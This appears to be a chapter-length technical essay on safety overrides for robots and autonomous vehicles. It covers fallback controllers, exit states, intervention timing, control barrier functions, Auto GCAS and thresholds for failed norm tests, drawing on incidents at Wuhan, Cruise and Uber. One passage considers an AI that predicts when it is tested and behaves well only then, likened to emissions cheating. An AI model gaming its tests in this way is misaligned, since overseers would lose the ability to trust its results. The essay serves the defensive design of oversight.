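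The next version carried its safety controller on board. This small industrial computer is separate from the main control system and steps in if that system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. Its reliability rating, performance level d, limits how often it may fail dangerously. Agility also added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt before the power goes off, or when the robot loses communication. According to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the actuators stay powered until the robot can stop without falling over. Staff at the customer's site also received a control pendant so they could intervene themselves.

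The onboard controller is a fallback controller much like the one Scheutz and Arnold propose. Agility still didn't consider it enough to protect people nearby and kept Digit behind physical barriers whenever its movement or balance posed a risk.

On 15 September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes AI algorithms and new sensors that detect people nearby and make the robot stop or sit if needed to avoid a collision. Digit 5 also gives visual and audible signals when it is about to move. Sitting is useful because a seated robot has less far to fall and may need little or no power to stay in place.

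These responses occur only if the robot's sensors and algorithms detect the person. Agility's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours, but earlier models had to work behind barriers, so most of those hours provide little evidence about how Digit 5 behaves in a crowded aisle. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids remain less predictable than wheeled robots and pose a bigger risk near people.

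### The draft standard for balancing robots

No published safety standard yet covers robots like Digit specifically. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial robots that actively balance on legs or wheels. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means the committee's members had begun to review the text. The draft still had to pass a wider vote of national standards bodies before publication. A second part will cover how companies install such robots in a particular workplace.

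Employees of Agility and Boston Dynamics, another robot maker, help lead the United States delegation working on the standard. They know how these machines fail, but they also have a commercial interest in what the standard requires.

The standard wouldn't cover the earthquake robot. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it leaves out medical and rehabilitation robots, robots that people ride, and inherently dangerous loads such as molten metal. Even after it is published, a designer would need other guidance on how a humanoid should stop while holding a patient.

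### When standing still causes harm

A driverless car doesn't fall over when its motor stops, but where it stops still affects the risk. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state the car should reach when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Stopping in the lane and pulling onto the shoulder can both qualify, and which is safer depends on the traffic, the road and what the car can still do.

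On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said 100 or more taxis had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic and called the police.

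*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from one passenger, Lu Guanggu. Lu's taxi stopped abruptly on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road, and a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Customer service didn't answer Lu's repeated calls. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". Police reported no injuries, although videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stationary taxis.

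Police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure. On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the findings of an investigation, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). No official findings on the cause appear to have followed, and in September FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed what caused the failure.

The most likely explanation is a lost connection. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a July article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk response and stopped them where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software. The recorded message in Lu's taxi also fits this explanation. If it is correct, the cars had the same weakness as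 the Digit that fell when it lost its external controller, because in both cases a broken link put the machine into a bad end state.

Zhu argued that the cars should have pulled over to the roadside. At least one apparently could still drive, since Lu's taxi left the main carriageway once its emergency call system responded. A new Chinese national standard, awaiting approval in July, would require driverless cars to handle such situations with their onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

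Each stop did more harm because many cars stopped at once. Traffic can usually get around a single stationary taxi, but dozens can block a ring road and delay the people coming to help. In *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, a report in a South Korean technology newspaper, 김 (2026) relays the view of Chinese media that a stop can be right for one car and still endanger city traffic when many cars make it together. Waymo's driverless taxis caused similar congestion in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights and the cars stalled. Designers of a fleet should therefore check what happens if every robot enters its safe state at once, and should not let one fault or one person's command halt them all without further safeguards.

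The authorities also treated the stoppage as an industry-wide problem. China suspended new permits for driverless vehicles, as The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported in April. Permits were in force again by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). Apollo Go took longer to return to Wuhan. Passengers could hail its cars in some outer districts from August, but in November local officials were still describing road tests to prepare for a phased return to commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

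### When pulling over causes harm

Requiring a car to leave the lane whenever it can, as the events in Wuhan might suggest, is also unsafe. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it and dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres). Gioino (2026) gives the same distance in *“萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放*.

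In a recall notice to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that November, Cruise explained that the car's collision detection had classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled out of traffic. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay where they were after a similar collision.

It would have been better for the car to stay where it had stopped than to move again, because other drivers could see a stationary car and steer round it, but the woman under it couldn't protect herself. An override should therefore check whether anyone is touching the robot, under it or caught in it before moving it again. If the robot's sensors can't rule that out, staying still with warning lights on is usually better, even in a traffic lane.

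### A procedure for defining exit states

Neither "stop where you are" nor "get out of the way" works in every situation, so designers have to specify when each end state applies. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that companies define "approved exit states" for industrial robots whose permission to act may be withdrawn partway through a job. Some factories already have suitable exit states in their control standards or in the positions equipment moves to when it fails, but engineers should check that these cover every stage of the work.

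Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes a robot that has lost its authority to act from one that has broken down. A robot that fails a norms test in simulation usually has a charged battery and working motors and sensors, so the override can use a careful exit that a damaged robot couldn't carry out. The robot's AI is the part under suspicion, so the exit shouldn't depend on its judgement.

A workable procedure could run as follows:

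1. Divide the task into phases, with a new phase wherever the right way to stop changes. For a lift, these might be reaching, taking the weight, carrying, lowering and letting go.
2. For each phase, write down what the robot is holding or supporting, and what would happen if it let go.
3. List the surroundings that would change the answer, such as stairs, traffic, water or a person within reach. Include only those that the override can detect without the AI, and decide what it should assume when it can't tell.
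4. List the functions that may be missing: the radio link, a sensor, an arm, balance or power.
5. For each combination, rank the possible exit states from best to worst. State what the robot needs in order to reach each one, and end with a last resort that needs almost nothing.
6. Work out how long the robot can stay in each state, and who has to come before that time runs out.
7. Give the ranking to people who know the task, such as nurses or rescue workers, and ask them where it would hurt someone.

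Six phases, three kinds of load, four kinds of surroundings and four levels of remaining function make 288 combinations. Many will have the same stopping state, because an empty-handed robot on level ground can nearly always sit down and switch its motors off. Designers can merge those cases and spend their time on the ones where the robot is holding something it mustn't drop.

The procedure also distinguishes safe states from recoverable ones, in which the fallback controller can still reach a safe state. A robot halfway down a staircase with a patient can't safely stay there for long, but it may be in a recoverable state because it could continue to the landing.

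### A robot carrying an injured person

Suppose the earthquake robot's AI fails its test while the real robot is working with a casualty. The override has taken over, and the motors and sensors still work. The exits might look like this:

| Phase | Preferred exit | If the robot can't reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching with empty arms | Stop away from people, sit and cut motor power | Stand still with power on and warn people to keep clear |
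| Arms under the person, no weight taken | Stay still, then withdraw slowly if the arms are clear | Hold still and call a rescuer to free the arms |
| Person just off the ground | Lower them onto the same spot | Hold them there and call for help |
| Carrying on level ground | Walk to a checked surface and put them down | Kneel, hold them low and call for help |
| Carrying on stairs or rubble | Continue slowly to the nearest landing or level ground | Keep both feet planted, hold the person and call for help |
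| Lowering the person | Finish the movement | Stop at the present height and call for help |
| Person on the ground, arms free | Step back, sit and cut motor power | Stand still with power on |

The best place to put someone down is often where the robot picked them up, because that surface has just supported their weight. This doesn't apply if the robot was moving them away from a fire, rising water or a wall about to collapse. Any other surface should be flat, longer than the person, free of debris, clear of traffic and falling material, and within reach of a stretcher team. Clinicians should set the limits for slope, speed and support of the head and back.

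The fallback controller has to find such a place by itself, and it can't run a sophisticated search if it has no machine learning or planning components, as Scheutz and Arnold prefer. A depth sensor and a simple geometric check could establish that a patch of ground is level and empty, but they couldn't distinguish solid concrete from a loose ceiling panel. Rescuers could therefore mark approved places on the robot's map as they work. The fallback controller could then retrace the robot's path to the last approved place it passed, over ground that has recently supported the robot.

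If no surface is free and the robot can kneel without tipping, it should usually do that first. A person who falls from 1 metre hits the ground at about 4.4 metres per second. From 0.3 metres, the speed is about 2.4 metres per second, and the impact has 30% of the energy. Kneeling also makes it easier for a rescuer to take the person from the robot's arms.

Holding still and calling for help is the better exit when any further movement might do more harm than waiting. The override may be unable to confirm what is beneath the casualty. Someone else may be trapped against the robot, or a damaged leg may have made walking unsafe. In stop-category terms this is a category 2 stop, and it lasts only as long as the energy does. The available holding time is

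t = (E − R) / P

where E is the energy left in the battery, R is the reserve for lowering the person and signalling, and P is the power the robot needs to hold them. With 250 watt-hours left, a reserve of 50 and a demand of 500 watts, the robot can hold the person for 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes. If rescuers are 40 minutes away, the override should look for a surface immediately, while the robot still has enough energy to reach one.

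The call for help may also fail, as Lu's calls from the taxi did. The robot should then use a siren and lights, and the onboard controller should keep following the exit plan without waiting for a reply. If nobody has come by the time only the battery reserve is left, the robot has to lower the person onto the least dangerous surface within reach, because otherwise it will drop them when the battery runs out.

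Once the casualty is down, the robot should move a metre or two away before it sits, so that it can't fall on them. The override can then cut power to the motors, but it should leave the radio, lights and siren on until a rescuer reaches the casualty.

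## Leaving enough time to intervene

A well-chosen exit is useful only if the override starts it in time. After a robot's behaviour becomes unacceptable, sensors must register it, the norms test must return a result, a signal must reach the override, the fallback controller must take over, and the robot must stop. This sequence may take about a second if a monitor checks every movement, but it can take many minutes if the test runs only occasionally.

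### Adding up the delay

Suppose a delivery robot is driving down a hospital corridor at 1.5 metres per second while a person walks towards it at 1.6. Until the robot brakes, the gap between them shrinks by 3.1 metres every second. If the robot needs 0.7 seconds to begin braking and then slows evenly to rest in 0.4 seconds, they use up

1.6 × (0.7 + 0.4) + 1.5 × 0.7 + ½ × 1.5 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 metres

The person walks for the full 1.1 seconds. The robot moves at full speed for the first 0.7 seconds and averages half its speed while braking.

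Now suppose the verdict comes from a large model that needs 1.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay before braking rises to 2.2 seconds, and the distance to about 7.8 metres. With illustrative times for the other stages, the two cases look like this:

| Stage | Quick verdict | Gap used | Slow verdict | Gap used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 0.10 s | 0.3 m | 0.10 s | 0.3 m |
| Verdict | 0.30 s | 0.9 m | 1.80 s | 5.6 m |
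| Signalling | 0.05 s | 0.2 m | 0.05 s | 0.2 m |
| Takeover | 0.25 s | 0.8 m | 0.25 s | 0.8 m |
| Stopping | 0.40 s | 0.9 m | 0.40 s | 0.9 m |
| Total | 1.10 s | 3.1 m | 2.60 s | 7.8 m |

Better brakes would hardly help the slower system. Even if the robot could stop instantly, it would still need 6.8 metres.

Industrial safety standards use the same arithmetic. ISO/TS 15066, whose requirements the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 took over, gives the separation that a robot must keep from a person as

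S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first three terms are the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops, the distance the robot covers while it reacts, and the distance it covers while it stops. C allows for how far part of a body can get past a sensor before being detected. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, designers have to assume the person is moving straight towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. If the last three terms add up to 0.3 metres, the robot with the quick verdict needs 3.4 metres.

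Designers should use the longest verdict time in this sum, not the average. If a model usually returns a verdict in 0.3 seconds but occasionally takes 1.8, the robot always needs the longer distance, unless the override treats a late verdict as a failure and brakes.

If the robot doesn't have that much distance, it has to drive more slowly. In a corridor with 5 metres of clear view, the robot with the slow verdict could drive at no more than about 0.55 metres per second if it braked equally hard. With 3.5 metres, no speed would be low enough, because the person covers that distance during the delay alone.

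A slow verdict may also be wrong by the time it arrives. Gao and colleagues point out that the robot's body and surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes, so an action that suited the scene when the cameras recorded it may no longer be suitable. A replacement command needs a check against current sensor readings just before the motors carry it out.

The takeover stage is often the easiest to shorten. The ethical core brings its shutdown controller up to date only after the copy has failed, which delays the takeover when the robot has the least time. A fallback controller could take over almost at once if it ran continuously, with its commands disconnected from the motors until the override.

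### How long a failing AI stays in charge

The ethical core runs its tests only now and then, so a robot whose AI has gone wrong keeps working until it fails a test and the override acts. This period is called the exposure time.

Suppose tests start at a regular interval T, and each one detects a bad AI with probability p. If the AI goes wrong at a random moment, the next test is on average T/2 away. The number of tests needed to catch it averages 1/p, so after the first test there are on average 1/p − 1 more, each a further T later. The average wait until the start of the successful test is

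T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

With a test every 10 minutes and an 80% chance of detection, this comes to 7.5 minutes.

Tests at unpredictable times take longer to catch the fault. If tests still average one every T, but are equally likely to start at any moment however long ago the last one was, the average wait for the next test is always T. Successful tests arrive at a rate of p/T, so the average wait for one is T/p, or 12.5 minutes. The extra five minutes arise because random tests leave some long gaps and some short ones, and an AI is more likely to go wrong during a long gap.

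The difference is greater for long exposures. An AI that goes wrong under the regular schedule faces three tests in the next half hour and goes undetected by all three in 0.8% of cases. Under the memoryless schedule, it goes undetected for half an hour in about 9% of cases.

Designers then have to add the time taken by the test and the takeover. If the test lasts 90 seconds and the robot needs a minute to put down its load and stop, the averages rise to 10 and 15 minutes. Running 90-second tests back to back would reduce the regular schedule's average exposure only to about 3.6 minutes, in which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second could cover more than 300 metres. Designers can use occasional tests to detect that an AI has changed for the worse, but they need a live monitor to prevent a particular collision.

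Both formulas assume that every test has the same chance of catching a fault, whatever happened in the last one. But a test may miss a fault because none of its scenarios involve it, and repeating those scenarios won't help. If the tests catch 80% of faults at the first attempt and can never catch the rest, one faulty AI in five stays in charge until something else stops it. Adding new scenarios would then reduce exposure more than testing more often.

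### Regular or unpredictable tests

An AI that could predict the tests might behave well only during them, as Volkswagen's engines did in emissions tests, which would lower p. In the example, the memoryless schedule has the shorter average exposure only if predictability lowers the regular tests' detection rate from 80% to below about 57%. For an AI with no means or tendency to hide its behaviour, the regular schedule is better.

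Designers don't have to choose one extreme. In *Systems and methods for ensuring safe, norm-conforming and ethical behavior*, Scheutz and Arnold suggest drawing test times from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. They would also let designers fit the schedule to the robot's tasks before it starts work. If the gaps between tests average T with a standard deviation σ, the average wait for a successful test is

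T(1/p − 1/2) + σ²/(2T)

For 10-minute gaps with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, this is 7.7 minutes, only 12 seconds longer than with perfectly regular tests. An AI that knew when the last test took place could still be fairly confident that the next few minutes would be untested. Occasional extra tests at random times would remove that confidence while adding little exposure.

The AI is also less dangerous during a test if the robot moves slowly. Besides a limited mode and faked faults, Scheutz and Arnold suggest reducing the rate at which sensor signals and motor commands pass through the system. Virtual machines naturally slow down like this when the computer frees unused memory, so the slowdown needn't reveal the test to the AI.

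However, late sensor signals lengthen the first stage of the delay. In the corridor, holding them back by half a second would let the robot travel another 1.6 metres before braking. A speed limit enforced below the AI, with the sensors running normally, makes more sense for a robot among people. But slowing down protects people only during the test. With a 90-second test every 10 minutes, the robot would spend 85% of its time at full speed, when most of the exposure occurs.

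### The last moment at which an override can work

A robot can reach a point where it hasn't yet broken a rule but can no longer avoid breaking one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but no driver or controller can stop it in time. An override therefore has to act while the robot's state is still recoverable, meaning that the fallback controller can bring it to a safe state.

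For a robot approaching a wall, let d be the distance left, v the speed and a the hardest braking available. The distance that would remain after an emergency stop is

h = d − v²/(2a)

The robot is recoverable as long as h is at least zero. The corridor robot brakes at 3.75 metres per second squared, so at full speed it needs 0.3 metres to stop. If the takeover takes time τ, a robot moving at speed v also travels vτ before it brakes, and designers have to subtract that distance from h as well.

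Which states are recoverable depends on the fallback controller and on what the robot is carrying. If the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared without hurting the casualty in its arms, it needs 1.1 metres to stop instead of 0.3. Time can also run out while the robot is standing still, for example if its battery drains while it holds a casualty. Some machines, such as an aeroplane in flight, can't stop at all. The aeroplane's safe state may be a circle that it can keep flying until someone decides what to do.

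The Simplex architecture uses this boundary to decide when to switch from the AI to its verified backup. At each step, it predicts where the AI's next command would take the robot. The command goes through if the backup could still recover from there; otherwise, the backup takes over before the command is carried out. The guarantee depends on the boundary and the backup, not on the AI's design, so engineers can retrain the AI without verifying the override again.

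Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to check whether a state is recoverable. Engineers can calculate the whole set of recoverable states in advance, which makes the check fast. But the calculation becomes too hard for complicated machines, and the results tend to leave out many recoverable states, so the override triggers too often. They can instead simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the predicted state while the robot works, and check that it ends somewhere safe without breaking a limit on the way. This needs more computing power, and the forecast becomes less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer. If the backup can't find a new safe manoeuvre at some step, it can still follow the last one it found.

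When a robot's simulated copy fails a norms test, there is more freedom to choose when to override the robot, because harm may not be imminent. The rescue robot might be standing on one foot on loose rubble when its copy fails. If the fallback controller can recover only when both feet are down, the override should wait half a second for the foot to land before it freezes the AI, because taking over immediately could make the robot fall.

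### Braking gradually with a control barrier function

Simplex leaves the AI in full control until the boundary and then switches abruptly. If the override hands control straight back, the robot may flick between the two controllers, which wears out motors and alarms passengers. A control barrier function limits how fast the robot may approach the boundary in the first place. It requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

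where α is a positive number that the designers choose. When the margin h is large, the robot may use it up quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate does too, so h never becomes negative.

For the robot approaching the wall, the condition becomes a limit on its acceleration u:

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

Suppose α is 2 per second and the corridor robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second. Two metres from the wall, the formula permits any acceleration up to 4.75 metres per second squared, so the limit would rarely change what the AI does. At one metre, the robot has to brake gently, at 0.25 metres per second squared. The required braking rises to 2.75 at half a metre and to the full 3.75 at 0.3 metres. Simplex would have done nothing until 0.3 metres and then braked as hard as it could. The override compares the AI's command with the limit and, if the command exceeds it, substitutes the nearest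 command that satisfies it.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related method on a modified F-16 fighter at Edwards Air Force Base. Their system predicts whether a backup manoeuvre could still return the aircraft to normal flight without breaking a limit. As the aircraft nears the point where the manoeuvre would no longer work, the system mixes the pilot's command with the backup's. The backup's share ranges from 0, which leaves the pilot in full control, to 1, which gives the backup full control.

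In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the system kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, g-force and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Singletary and colleagues believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. The pilot was human, but the method doesn't depend on that.

Mixing the backup's commands with the pilot's works well when the backup does a stronger version of what the pilot should be doing, such as pulling up. It could fail when the average of two safe actions is unsafe. For example, if the AI steers left around a person and the backup steers right, the combined command could send the robot straight into them. Mixing also leaves the AI with some influence, which is acceptable if the AI is competent but operates too close to safety limits. A failed norms test puts all the AI's choices in doubt, so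 switching fully to the backup is then safer.

### The system that pulls an F-16 out of a dive

The best evidence that an automatic override can act at the last moment comes from the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It prevents crashes in which an undamaged aircraft flies into the ground because its pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the US Air Force's research laboratory and NASA, and it entered service in late 2014.

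In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. A recorded voice warned of the altitude and then ordered the pilot to pull up. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three orders to recover. The student could hear none of this. At about the time of the third call, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

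The designers ranked the system's requirements:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Prevent collisions.

Avoiding collisions is the last priority of Auto GCAS, a collision avoidance system, because it takes control of an aircraft that a pilot is usually flying competently, and a mistaken takeover could itself cause a crash. If the sensors gave the wrong orientation, for instance, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It therefore does not intervene when a component it relies on has failed, during aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre.

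The second requirement is that the system not interfere with the pilot's mission. The system doesn't act during landings, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to open-source versions for other aircraft, explains that pilots will turn off a system that constantly interferes, and so lose its protection.

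The ranking also affects how engineers may use newer mathematics. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) applies control barrier functions to the same problem and treats avoiding needless recoveries as only part of a complete design. The system must also do no harm, which includes not pulling up so steeply that the wings stall.

Auto GCAS makes the same calculation as in the corridor example, with the ground in place of the approaching person. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. It takes over when the path meets the buffered terrain. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *gcas details*, the buffer includes the altitude the aircraft will lose while the system computes and passes on its command.

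The designers also needed to know how long Auto GCAS should wait to avoid interrupting an alert pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before the recovery would have just scraped the ground, and used the results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS acts with less time than that remaining, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the takeover doesn't count as a nuisance.

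The timing can be this precise partly because the F-16 uses a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. Pilots already train to recover this way, which helped them accept the system. Slower aircraft can't climb as steeply, so versions for them consider at least three manoeuvres: a climb straight ahead, to the left or to the right. A common approach is to wait until only one would still work, then use it.

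In December 2026 Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, said that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s and announced that Israel's F-16s would receive it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin gives the same totals in an undated account that appears to predate 2020, so the true numbers may now be higher. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

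### Why the ground is easier to avoid than a norm violation

Auto GCAS only has to avoid the ground, which doesn't move and is mapped. Everyone agrees that an aircraft shouldn't hit it. The system can calculate how many seconds remain before recovery becomes impossible, and the same manoeuvre is right nearly every time.

Most norms can't be measured this way. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) applies ideas from robot safety to AI systems that make small talk, support autism therapy at home and help calm pupils in schools. A separate observer model checks each proposed response against stated rules and can block it, request another or redirect the conversation. But instructions such as "be empathetic" are hard to turn into rules that a monitor can check, and a reply that comforts one person may hurt another.

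Harm can also build up gradually. A tutoring system might make each answer a little more advanced than the last until the pupil can't follow, although no single answer was wrong. Since there is no agreed point at which this becomes a violation, an override system can't calculate how much time is left to intervene. Ramnauth and colleagues don't promise formal guarantees, partly because their observer can't determine the situation with certainty.

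Some norms have a physical boundary. A care robot can measure its distance from a bathroom door it mustn't pass, or the force of its grip on someone's arm, and a control barrier function can enforce a limit on either. The rescue robot's ban on wounding people can only partly be enforced this way. Its override could limit the force of any contact with a bystander, but the robot has to touch casualties to lift them, so the limit has to depend on whom it is touching and why.

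Insults, lies and breaches of confidence have no physical boundary that a robot can be measured approaching, and it can't take back what it has said, so an override has to catch them before the robot speaks. A slow verdict does less harm here than in the corridor. A robot that pauses for 1.8 seconds before answering a patient may seem hesitant, but the pause doesn't injure anyone.

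## Setting the threshold for a failed test

The earlier an override acts, the less evidence it has, so it will stop some robots that weren't going to do anything wrong (false stops). If it waits for more evidence, it lets more real violations through. Designers therefore have to decide how likely a violation must be before the override acts.

### Why most failed tests are false alarms

Suppose the AI really is about to violate a norm in 1 test out of every 100,000. The test catches 95% of these cases, a figure known as its sensitivity, and it wrongly fails a sound AI 0.1% of the time. In 10 million tests:

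- 100 involve a real violation, and the test catches 95 of them.
- 9,999,900 involve a sound AI, and the test wrongly fails about 10,000 of them.

Only 95 of roughly 10,095 failed tests, or 0.94%, reflect real violations. Violations are so rare that a small error rate among sound AIs produces far more failed tests than the violations do.

A company that tests each of its 1,000 robots 100 times a day would see about one real violation and 100 false stops daily, or one false stop per robot about every ten days. Staff would soon want to turn the override off, as pilots do with a collision warning that constantly interferes.

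The share of failed tests that reflect a real violation depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all tests that involve one. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 49% of failed tests would reflect a real violation. The planners in the NormAct study broke the norm in about three trials out of four, so nearly every failed test there would reflect one. As engineers improve a robot's AI and violations become rarer, a failed test is less likely to reflect a real violation, so they need to revise the threshold.

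### Adding a second test

Suppose the override acts only if the AI also fails a second test with the same error rates. If the tests are independent, an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. Sensitivity then falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The share of double failures that are real is

(0.00001 × 0.9025) / (0.00001 × 0.9025 + 0.99999 × 0.000001) ≈ 90%

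The company's false stops drop from 100 a day to one every ten days, but the proportion of violations it misses rises from 5% to about 10%.

Two tests from the same scenario generator aren't independent. Suppose the generator's images of people lying on the ground are so crude that the robot's vision software mistakes them for rubble. A sound AI might step on a simulated person in both tests, although it would recognise a real one. Running one scenario twice is even less useful, because two copies of the AI made at the same moment would behave identically.

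Even a small overlap between the two tests' false alarms makes most double failures false. If 10% of the sound AIs that fail the first test also fail the second, only about 8% of double failures are real. With a 50% overlap, the figure is below 2%. Both tests will also miss the same violation if the generator never stages it.

A second test is more independent if another team writes it and runs it on a different simulator, or if it uses different evidence, such as logs of what the real robot has done. Engineers can measure how much the two tests' errors overlap by giving both tests to AIs they have good reason to think are sound and counting how many fail both.

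### When a stop is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a violation is real, given the test results so far. A stop costs S whether or not the robot needed it, in lost time, risk of a fall or delay to a casualty. If the violation is real, the stop averts harm H. Stopping therefore costs S for certain, while carrying on costs pH on average. It is better to stop when

pH > S, or p > S/H

If the robot could do 1,000 units of harm and stopping it would do 1, the threshold is 0.1%, and a single failed test is enough. If stopping it would do 100 units of harm, the threshold is 10%, so the override should wait for a second test. If stopping it would do more harm than it could prevent, the threshold is above 100% and the override should never be used. For example, the override shouldn't halt a robot that is lifting a patient just because the robot is about to say something rude.

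Cheap responses have low thresholds, which is why slowing down is often a good first step. Slowing down may avert only part of the harm. If it averts a fraction a, its threshold is S/(aH). Suppose slowing down costs 1 unit and averts 60% of the harm, while a halt costs 100 and averts all of it. Slowing down is worthwhile once p passes 0.17%. A halt becomes better than slowing down when

1,000p − 100 > 600p − 1

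which is when p is above about 25%. The robot should therefore slow down after one failed test and halt after two. If the second test takes 90 seconds, the company's 100 daily false alarms cost it 2.5 hours of slow running across all 1,000 robots.

If the AI passes the second test, p falls to about 0.05% and the robot can return to full speed. That is still nearly 50 times the original probability, so the override should test this robot more often for a while.

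This sequence needs enough time for a second test. If an arm is swinging towards someone's head, the decision whether to override has to be based on the evidence already available.

### Applying the rule to the patent's scores

*Systems and methods for ensuring safe, norm-conforming and ethical behavior* suggests scoring the AI from 1 to 10 and gives example thresholds. An AI that scores 5 or less fails, and the core overrides it. An AI that scores 8 or more passes. An AI that scores in between is put on probation. It keeps working, but the core may test it more often and notify its developers or owner, and engineers may examine it at its next service.

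To use the stopping rule, designers need to know how often bad and sound AIs receive each score. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and some invented frequencies, the scores might mean this:

| Score | Share of bad AIs | Share of sound AIs | Probability of a real violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | 95% | 0.1% | 0.94% |
| 6 or 7 | 4% | 0.9% | 0.004% |
| 8 or more | 1% | 99% | 0.00001% |

With the costs in the previous example, a score of 5 justifies slowing the robot and testing it again, but not the shutdown that the patent prescribes. A score of 6 or 7 justifies only measures with very low costs, such as extra tests on a copy, which don't interrupt the robot's work. Scheutz and Arnold also let the core use an AI's past results, which makes sense because weak evidence adds up. If the tests were independent, four probationary scores in a row would raise the probability to about 0.4%,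 which is enough to justify slowing the robot.

A fixed threshold is a poor fit for a robot whose situation keeps changing. Shutting the robot down does far more harm when it is carrying a casualty downstairs than when it is standing in an empty corridor, so an override should require stronger evidence on the stairs.

Violations also differ in how much harm they would do. In one of the patent's examples, the copy kills an injured person because dead victims don't need rescuing. Even a small chance of that justifies a stronger intervention than near-certainty that the robot will jump a queue. Designers should record the severity of a violation separately from the probability that it is real, because a single score can't show both.

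### Uber's one-second delay

On 18 March 2018 a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a feature of the car's software called "action suppression". When the car detected an emergency that called for hard braking, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator could also take over during that second. Uber said it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

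The car's data show how the last few seconds went:

- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
- **5.2 to 1.5 seconds:** The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The software discarded her earlier positions at each change, so it didn't work out that she was crossing.
- **1.2 seconds:** At 43 miles per hour, the software recognised the emergency and began to suppress braking. It didn't alert the operator.
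- **0.2 seconds:** The suppression ended. The software didn't use full braking just to soften a collision it couldn't avoid, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually.
- **Impact:** The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

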